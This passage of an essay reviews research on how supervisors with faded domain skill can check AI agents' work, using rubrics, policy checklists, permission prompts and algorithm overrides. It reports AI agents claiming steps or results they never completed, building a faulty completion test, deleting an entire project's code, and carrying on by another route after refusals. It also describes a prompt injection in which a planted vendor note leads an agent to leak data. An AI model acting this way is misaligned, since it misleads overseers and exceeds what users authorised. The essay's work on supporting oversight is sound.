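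The two readers then met and narrowed that question to outcomes. They now counted an agent as compliant if the final state of the data fitted the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. When they labeled the conversations again, they agreed on 74.2 percent. But both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 49 to 63 percent, and kappa stayed at about 0.3. Kappa can look low when most answers are the same. Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed to avoid that problem, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. It is therefore unclear how much the narrower question helped.

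A supervisor who judges only outcomes also misses some violations. If the agent claims an exemption on Monday and obtains the certificate on Friday, the final file is complete even though the agent broke the policy on Monday. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8 to 17 percent of agents' changes to data violated the policy even though the final data was right.

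Checking work against written rules is difficult even for people with legal training. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked six lawyers, law graduates and law students to judge 120 AI-written excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems. Each excerpt received scores from three of them, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU's AI Act. One excerpt about a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance and can give larger gaps between scores more weight. Alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues describe as "too low for drawing strong conclusions". A strict rater and a lenient one caused much of the disagreement, and alpha rises to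 0.786 without them.

| Question | Who judged | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply deliver what the user asked for? (Glass and Miron) | The codebook's author and a coached volunteer | 96.7% | κ = 0.93 |
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? (Im) | Im and a colleague | 84.2% | κ = 0.69 |
| Was the agent right to change the data, or to leave it alone? (Im) | The same two people | 75.0% | κ = 0.48 |
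| Did the agent follow the policy? (Im) | The same two people | 65.0%, then 74.2% | κ = 0.32, then 0.31 |
| Does this system comply with the article? (Marino and colleagues) | Three people with legal training per excerpt | Not reported | α = 0.65 |

These results fit the idea that losing domain skill impairs a person's use of crisp rules less than their use of interpretive ones, but they don't prove it. The studies used very different material, and none compared people with and without the relevant skill on both kinds of rule. Judging whether a short reply answers a question mostly takes ordinary reading ability, which the volunteer had. Disagreement among lawyers shows that an interpretive rule is hard to apply even for trained people, but it doesn't show that the rule gets harder for someone who has lost the training.

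The out-of-practice airline pilots are evidence against the idea that deskilled supervisors can reliably check work against written rules. Some of the pilots flew below the minimum altitude printed on their chart, even though a minimum altitude is a very clear rule. Deskilled supervisors may likewise fail to look at a policy that is filed away, so it is safer to give them a checklist that they must complete before they can approve the work.

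### Turning an expert's standard into a list

A rubric is a list of criteria that lets other people apply an expert's standard. It is meant to replace one rule that requires interpretation with several clear-cut ones. For example, the manager might ask whether the agent used this month's rate tables and looked up the delivery rule for each state, instead of asking whether it took reasonable care.

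In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a list conveys knowledge from one person to another. They held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states on how AI images should show certain objects, then wrote a rubric for each object. A researcher who had led the workshops and a colleague who had not dealt with the participants both applied it to 50 images.

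One criterion for the guide cane, a mobility aid for blind people, was that the body must have "sections that are a white color". The two researchers agreed on 88 percent of images. They disagreed on the rest because one of them thought the cane needed at least two white sections. The team could fix this by writing "at least one section".

The workshop leader and the colleague agreed on only 58 percent of images when they judged whether a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was free of "heavy embellishment". The colleague took this to mean no embellishment at all. The workshop leader knew that participants accepted a decorated gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The rubric did not mention this distinction, so the colleague could not have worked it out by reading more carefully.

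This is the most direct evidence for the distinction between crisp and interpretive rules, because people with and without the relevant knowledge applied both kinds. But it comes from a few pairs of researchers and one set of objects. Their agreement on the final verdict also ranged from 64 percent for the cane to 100 percent for a racing boat. The perfect score means little, since the workshop leader had rejected every image of the boat.

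If the finance manager wrote the tax policy, he is in the same position as the workshop leader. He probably remembers what he meant by an "unusual" exemption claim, even if he can no longer prepare a return. His successor will have only the policy's wording to go by. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving people examples and guidance on borderline cases, which the manager should write while he still remembers what he meant.

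A rubric can also be wrong. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two people with experience evaluating language models to choose the better AI response in each of 100 pairs. They chose correctly 92 percent of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61 percent of the time with rubrics generated by Google's Gemini. Guessing would give 50 percent. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment does not show how much a good one adds. The researchers also chose pairs that were easy to get wrong, for example because the worse response was longer or better formatted.

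One request in the benchmark shows how a generated rubric can mislead. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires a response to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it favors a response that assumes 3 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating rubrics, and the best reproduced only 54 percent of the human-written criteria. Newer models may do better, but the manager would be unwise to rely solely on a checklist his agent wrote for its own work.

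Even a good rubric covers only what its author could specify in advance. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists what a follow-up to their own research would have to achieve, and turned the answers into rubrics. AI agents did the follow-up research and wrote the papers, and an AI judge applied the rubrics. The scientists then read some of the papers themselves.

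The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. They matched about 80 percent of the time on weaknesses that a scientist had raised as a reviewer and that the rubrics covered. They matched only 64 to 69 percent of the time on scientific quality and impact, depending on how the researchers averaged the results. The perfect match on goals may be less impressive because none of the 135 papers met every condition, so a judge inclined to fail everything could have done well.

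One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric included questions about the paper's use of the literature, but the AI judge passed the paper because it contained many comparisons with earlier methods. Similarly, a tax checklist can show that every exemption has a certificate, but not whether the firm has taken a sensible position on a sale that the law treats ambiguously.

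### Checking a policy clause by clause

Im proposes turning each clause of a policy into a test of individual events in the record, and setting apart whatever remains open to interpretation. The manager could do this for his tax policy as follows:

1. Split the policy into clauses that each contain one requirement.
2. For each clause, write down when it applies and what he would find in the record if the agent had followed it.
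3. Name the place to look, preferably a record that the agent cannot edit.
4. List the questions that the record cannot answer, and name someone who still prepares returns to answer them.
5. Have a colleague apply the list to a few old returns, and rewrite any clause on which they disagree.

| Clause | What to check | Where to look | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people must sign any payment above $10,000 | Two different people approved it before the money left | The bank's approval log | Whether two linked payments count as one |
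| Claim no exemption without a certificate on file | Each exempt customer has a certificate that was valid on the date of sale | The ledger and the certificate folder | Whether the certificate covers what the customer bought |
| File each return by the state's deadline | The date on the receipt is no later than the deadline | The state's filing site | Usually nothing |
| Query any unusual exemption claim before filing | Someone queried every exempt sale that was above $5,000 or to a new customer | The ledger and the firm's email | Whether any other claim is unusual |
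| Take reasonable care when classifying sales | No single event shows this | None | All of it |

Suppose the return claims exemptions for 40 customers. The manager finds that 37 certificates are valid, one expired last year, and two are missing. He can hold the three claims that lack valid certificates without knowing why states exempt some sales.

But one of the 37 valid certificates is a resale certificate from a restaurant that bought an oven. Resale certificates generally cover goods that the buyer will sell on, and the restaurant is going to cook with the oven, so the claim is wrong even though it passes the check. The manager may remember this kind of mistake from his years of preparing returns, but his successor would have no reason to suspect it.

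Im tested a very simple check of this kind and found a similar limit. The check compares whether a customer's request called for a database change with whether the agent made one. The two readers had found 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The check caught 24 of these, including all 11 in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the request called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

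Giving an AI judge the whole policy made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. Without the policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 34 of the 53 wrong decisions and wrongly failed 11 of the 55 conversations that the readers considered right in every respect. With the policy, it flagged 51 of the 53 but wrongly failed 40 of the 55. Its d′ was about 1.2 in both cases. The simple check wrongly failed only two of the 55, for a d′ of about 1.7, but it had an advantage over the AI judge because the benchmark specifies in advance which requests call for a change. In an office, somebody who knows the work has to specify that.

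### When the record is wrong

An agent can report a step that it never took. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI models to open a set of files one at a time, as an auditor might require. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions, then used a shortcut each time. Nine people who read only the models' written replies identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed the instruction. The automatic log of the models' tool calls showed which sessions those were. Shin argues that no reader could reliably detect such shortcuts from text alone. That seems too strong, because a reply may contain a detail that exposes one.

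The problem also appears in newer models. Lee and colleagues compared the agents' research papers with their code and logs, and found that in 68 of the 135 papers, the agent claimed work it had not completed. GPT-6 Astra made such claims in one of its 15 papers, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, made them in 12.

Some false reports come from a faulty check. Claude Fable 5 planned a series of experiments but left four out of the program that ran the series. It then built a completion test from that program's list, and the test reported that all 41 runs were complete. An agent could make the same mistake with exemption certificates by listing the customers it had checked and then confirming that it had checked everyone on the list. The manager can avoid this by taking the list of exempt customers from the ledger.

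Making the violation impossible is safer still. When Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut, the share of sessions in which the model followed the instruction rose from zero to about 75 percent. Similarly, the firm could ask its bank to refuse any payment above $10,000 without two approvals, so the manager would not have to check for them.

A record can also omit a step that did happen. In part of the airline and retail study, an AI checker reviewed each change before the agent made it, but saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case an order's status appeared at character 950, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times, usually on the grounds that nothing confirmed the status. The manager's one-page summary could mislead him in the same way. If it does not mention a certificate, he should look in the folder before concluding there isn't one.

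Even a complete and accurate record may show only that a step took place. Two approvals in the bank's log could come from people who clicked without reading. The bank would then have followed its rule on signatures without getting the second review that the rule was meant to provide.

### Who keeps the rules up to date

Written rules go out of date, and a deskilled supervisor may not notice. Suppose the firm's policy has a clause, dating from when the manager prepared returns himself, that requires it to tax delivery in a certain state, but the state has since exempted delivery. An agent that follows current law will leave delivery untaxed. If the manager uses a checklist based on the old policy, he will mark a correct return as faulty, and if he changes it, he will introduce an error.

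Changes in the law are public, so someone can check for them once a month. Gaps in the firm's own policy are harder to find. People who prepare returns discover a gap when a new kind of sale fits none of the clauses and they have to ask what to do. An agent may choose a treatment without asking, and the checklist answers will still look fine because none of the questions cover the new kind of sale.

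AI can help maintain the rules, but someone who knows the work still has to correct them. Lee and colleagues had an AI agent draft the instructions and rubrics for their 15 research problems, and scientists then made 112 edits to the drafts. Lee and colleagues also suggest turning the weaknesses that scientists find in finished papers into new rubric items. The firm could similarly pay an outside accountant, one who still prepares tax returns, to edit its policy once a year.

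The accountant should also review a few of the agent's finished returns, because a missing rule is easier to notice in the work than in the policy. For example, the accountant would see that the certificate does not cover the restaurant's oven. The firm could then add a clause requiring the agent to record what each customer will do with the goods. The manager could check for that entry himself, although he might still need help to judge less obvious cases.

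## Deciding whether an action is within the agent's scope

The finance manager is much less likely to be wrong about what he asked the agent to do than about tax law or what his firm's policy means. If the agent amends last year's return, he doesn't need to know any tax law to see that he never asked for that. Of his four judgments, deciding whether an action is within scope should therefore depend least on domain skill.

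Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people remain the only source of truth about their own intentions. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves many choices open, and the right ones depend on things the user did not write down, such as how much risk they accept. A better AI model can guess these things more accurately, but it still has not been told them. All 21 deployed agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined involve the user in security decisions, 15 of them by asking for approval while the agent works.

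The manager's firm may not let him approve a payment above a certain size, even if he wants to. He may also have no view about an action until the agent proposes it. And even when he is certain what he authorized, he has to understand the agent's request to tell whether the action is covered.

### Requests a supervisor can understand

A person who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" knows what will happen if they agree. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give a contrasting example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a line of shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The line checked that the file existed, edited it and searched it for the new word. It changed only one word, but a user who can't read shell commands could not have told it from a line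 that erased the file.

Expertise does not always help either. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but the command runs whatever code setup.py contains. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop only helps if that person "can independently see into the loop".

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the prompt matters. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so the request alone gives no sign that the file contains the rows the user wanted to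 withhold.

The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. d′ can be calculated from the results by counting a refused violation as a hit and a refused legitimate request as a false alarm.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median time |
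|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 s |

People read in the statement of the consequence that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. They still had to compare this with the instructions, because the statement did not identify it as a violation.

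Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step only rearranged that information and may not have helped. After adjustment, it reduced approvals of violations by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either arrangement. Half of the requests were violations, a far higher share than most supervisors will see, so the volunteers had more reason than usual to stay suspicious.

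### A simulated day with an assistant

The closest test of the scope judgment is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026). It recruited people in the United States who did not work in the software industry and analyzed results from 113 of them. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the person's private messages. Every prompt described the action in everyday language.

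One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by setting a standing rule (allow, ask each time or never allow) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

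| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who approved every action also let through 94.1 percent of the required ones, so they wrongly refused 5.9 percent. Their sensitivity was

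d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) = 0.24 + 1.56 ≈ 1.8.

That is higher than the d′ of about 1.1 for the people with teaching experience who looked for planted errors in an AI's grading, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action and needed no specialist knowledge. Their d′ comes from group averages, so it does not show how much individuals varied.

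The group was much better at refusing some kinds of overreach than others. When the assistant asked to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, 88 percent agreed. Only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were traveling, and between 32 and 35 percent agreed to each of the other five actions. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked 68 percent of overreach, and its d′ rises to about 2.0.

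The phone call was free and might have helped, so participants may have been judging whether they liked the idea instead of whether they had asked for it. Outside the study that would be reasonable, because a supervisor who understands an unrequested action and agrees to it has authorized it. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what each participant wanted, so some of the approvals counted as misses may have been sensible decisions.

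But that can't be the whole explanation, because people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should ever do certain things without a request, such as reading their private messages. In 56 cases, a participant who later set standing rules had answered "never" and then received a prompt for that kind of action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons or forgotten their answer, and we can't tell which from the study.

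### Why standing rules blocked less

The participants with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among participants in the original random assignment. The standing-rules group also blocked less than the automated-review group, but that gap was smaller and did not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

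Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81 percent), so most of the rules left the decision to them. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them, about two thirds.

People may have been reluctant to choose a firmer rule partly because the categories were broad. A person who forbade all spending would have lost the ride to the airport. But the assistant never needed private information to do its job, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They did not know in advance what the assistant would request, so keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

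It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt, which would leave a more permissive group to answer. But that can't account for the whole difference. For example, 15 of the 35 people with standing rules approved the public post. That is 43 percent, even counting everyone who saw no prompt for it as a refusal, and about twice the rate among people who were asked to approve every action. Participants may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so a supervisor's confidence in his permission settings is weak evidence of how well they protect him.

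### Approval fatigue and lost skill

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. People who use agents for work may face hundreds, and many stop reading them. This approval fatigue affects even people who have the skill they need.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. So Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

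Deskilling cannot explain that decline, because nobody forgets in one session what a dangerous command looks like. Fatigue probably does, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue does not explain why so many testers approved the command early on. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot calculate d′. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automated screening.

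Software practitioners describe the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, and another reads nothing when a deadline is three hours away. These are self-reports, and people probably make themselves sound more careful than they are.

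When the practitioners do look at a request, scope is one of the main things they consider. Two thirds said they are less likely to approve a request that does not fit the task they gave the agent. But an agent's technical permissions do not always match its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it also changed other projects, which it had permission to edit.

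Zhong and colleagues found similar cases among 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 50 of the reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. For example, one user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the action's effect clear (a few reports involved both). People who catch a bad request rarely report it, so these figures can't show how often users catch them. They do suggest that review fails more often because nobody looked than because someone looked and did not understand.

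Fatigue and lost skill need different remedies. If the manager refuses a request at nine in the morning but approves an identical one at five, after sixty others, he understands it and needs fewer requests. If he approves it both times but refuses once a colleague explains what it does, he doesn't understand it, and he needs a description in plain words rather than fewer requests.

Over time, fatigue may also contribute to deskilling. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that people who automatically accepted a coding agent's changes understood the code less well than people who reviewed each file, though people who understood less may have been more inclined to accept changes automatically. It is still unclear how many requests a person can judge properly in a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, but it simulates fatigue rather than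 measuring it in people.

### Other ways to ask for permission

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they can barely inspect or control, but the tax office has other options.

| Design | In the tax office | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
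|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The manager confirms every filing and payment | He sees the exact amount and account | He may stop reading if there are many |
| Approving a plan | He reads the agent's list of steps before it starts | He can reject a whole approach before anything happens | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Standing limits | The bank pays only the nine states' tax agencies | They work even when he is tired or away | He has to foresee what the agent will need |
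| Automated screening | A second AI model holds unusual payments | It does not tire, and it can read technical requests | It has to guess what he authorized |
| Reversible actions | He can cancel a payment until the evening | A wrong approval does less harm | Someone must notice in time, and some actions are final |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they prefer another technical approach, so the difference does not measure how well they judge scope. Still, a plan lets the supervisor refuse a whole approach rather than just one step. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued in some other way, and the practitioner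 could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

A standing limit can fail to restrict an agent if it is worded too broadly. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to look up prices in a sales folder and tells it that it may always search files. The agent can later use the same permission to search the user's entire home folder, and if it also has permission to send email, it can send what it finds to someone outside the company.

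Li and colleagues built a system that lets users grant narrower permissions, such as searching only the current folder. In a trial with 16 people, participants gave lasting permission 3.5 times as often when they could limit it this way, and 15 preferred the new system. The trial shows that people will use narrow limits if a system offers them, but not that they will choose the right ones.

Yan suggests that a system could also propose rules based on past decisions. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow all messages to that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or time pressure, and a rule based on such approvals would make a careless habit permanent. The manager should therefore confirm any proposed rule when he is not in the middle of other work.

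Automated screening did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 89 percent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. An earlier version did similarly well on real cases, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

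In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to some code. The agent took this to include a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The screening model had no way to determine whether the user wanted that. A deskilled supervisor knows what he asked for but may not recognize which actions are risky, so it makes sense to have the screening model find the risky actions and the supervisor say whether he asked for them. This division of work is not enough on its own. In Yan's experiment, the automated review referred every case of overreach to the participants, who still approved 46 percent of them.

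Making actions reversible reduces the harm from those approvals. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The user reviews the changes at the end instead of approving commands whose effects he has to guess. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Rejecting changes can't undo the leak of a password, so the system still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

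Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone, and require an extra confirmation when it can't. Deskilled supervisors could use this information well, because being more careful with a final decision takes no domain skill.

### The tax agent's request to file and pay

Suppose the tax agent asks the manager to approve "submission and ACH debit, acct. 4417". He could easily approve this without realizing that account 4417 is the payroll account. A better prompt would show that the agent is asking to file October's return in one state and pay that state $12,000 from the payroll account. It would also include his instruction to use the operating account, and a note that he can amend the return later but can't recall the payment after five o'clock. He could then see that the payment goes against his instruction, even if he last prepared a return years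 ago.

Other requests are harder to put into plain words. Suppose the agent wants to submit a "business account update" in a tenth state. The form actually registers the firm as a seller there, and the state will then expect regular tax returns. The manager knows he never asked to register, but he needs a plain description to see that the form does this, and whoever writes the description has to understand the form. If the agent writes it, any misunderstanding the agent has will carry over into the prompt.

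Hossain and colleagues build the prompt from an independent record of the agent's actions, so that it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Such a record could show that the agent filled in the form and where the agent would send it, but not the form's legal effect. The firm could have an accountant write a plain description of each form the agent normally uses, and could send any other form to the accountant before the manager decides.

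Even a clear description of an action may not show whether it is within the agent's scope. An instruction to "handle our sales tax" arguably covers registering the firm in a tenth state if its new warehouse makes registration there mandatory. The manager would then need to know the law to tell whether the agent had exceeded his instructions.

The same problem can arise with an ordinary payment. If the supervisor told the agent to "pay what we owe", whether paying $12,000 is within scope depends on whether the firm owes it. In the state that exempts delivery from tax, the firm owes only $11,520, so the agent is about to pay $480 he never authorized. Knowing what he wanted doesn't help him notice this, because the scope he set depends on a tax calculation he can no longer check.

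He could set limits that need no calculation, such as allowing payments only to the nine state agencies, only from the operating account and never above $13,000. The bank could then stop a payment to a stranger or one with an extra zero, but the $12,000 payment would still go through.

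## Noticing what the agent did not know

A supervisor who can no longer check an agent's reasoning may still know something the agent doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always does, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, even if it usually predicts better than the observer does, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

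The observer does this in three steps, though it seems like a single thought. He has to know the fact, see that it matters, and change the prediction by the right amount. The finance manager goes through the same steps when his firm leases a warehouse in a tenth state and the agent, which has access to just the ledger, prepares tax returns for only nine.

| Step | The broken leg | The warehouse | What the manager needs |
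|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the fact | The observer saw the plaster cast | Someone mentioned the lease at a meeting | To be where the news arrives |
| Seeing that it matters | People with broken legs tend to stay at home | Premises in a state can oblige a seller to collect its tax | Some domain skill |
| Adjusting by the right amount | The chance of a cinema trip falls to almost nothing | The firm may owe tax on some sales from a certain date | More domain skill |

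The first step takes no domain skill. A receptionist who signed for the warehouse keys knows the fact as well as any accountant does. The second step takes domain skill unless the connection is common knowledge, as it is with a broken leg. The third usually takes the most skill, because someone can know that a lease affects the tax without knowing which sales it affects.

People may also overrule a formula because of a fact that has little bearing on the outcome, such as the man in the cinema example having looked tired at lunch. Whether overrides help therefore depends on how often people act on facts that matter, such as a broken leg, rather than ones that don't. Researchers have studied this in child welfare, criminal courts and radiology.

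### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that condensed government records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen the wrong score for some families, though most of the errors were small.

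De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers followed scores that were wrong. Their data covered 11,802 reports. Among those with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60 percent of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15 percent in the second.

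Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Their corrections were noticeable only at the top of the scale, where the tool flagged a report for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

These results don't show that anyone realized a score was wrong, because a worker who paid little attention to the score and read the family's file would have made much the same decisions. In either case, the worker used facts that the score had left out.

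De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers still heard the calls and could still open the original records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. The study doesn't show whether people hired later would do as well. It also could not test what would have happened if the tool had explained its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have satisfied workers enough that they stopped opening the records. The finance manager's one-page summary could easily have that second effect.

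### Judges who overruled an algorithm

Bail judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm recommended release or detention in each case, and the judges overrode it 18 percent of the time.

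A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more cautious, which says nothing about how well she judges risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Both rates count only released defendants. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of those 80 miss court or get arrested, her rate is 17.5 percent. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the algorithm ranked safest would have done so, its rate is 13.75 percent, and her overrides raised the rate by 3.75 percentage points.

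Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the results from judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm alone would have, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, but the standard error on that share is about 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

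The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and they used the information it did have in much the same way. Judges in this court usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so good and bad judges had largely the same facts. The difference must have come mostly from the second and third steps, seeing which facts mattered and how much.

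The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

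Vivid events also misled the weaker judges. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that case was almost no help in judging the next, unrelated defendant. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

Years of experience did not predict which judges did well. This casts some doubt on the idea that anyone who keeps practicing will retain the ability to recognize a relevant fact. One possible reason is that judges do not learn enough about how their decisions turned out, and Angelova and colleagues suggest giving them regular feedback on defendants who went on to commit misconduct. The manager used to get some feedback like this, because a state would write to him if a return was wrong.

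The judges behind the 90 percent figure were predicting what people would do, and even the best predictions of behavior are often wrong. Someone who knows tax law can usually find out whether a lease creates a tax obligation, so the figure is not a forecast for tax offices.

### Radiologists who had the right facts

The third step causes trouble even for people who clearly have a relevant fact. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI had not seen. The researchers judged every reading against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

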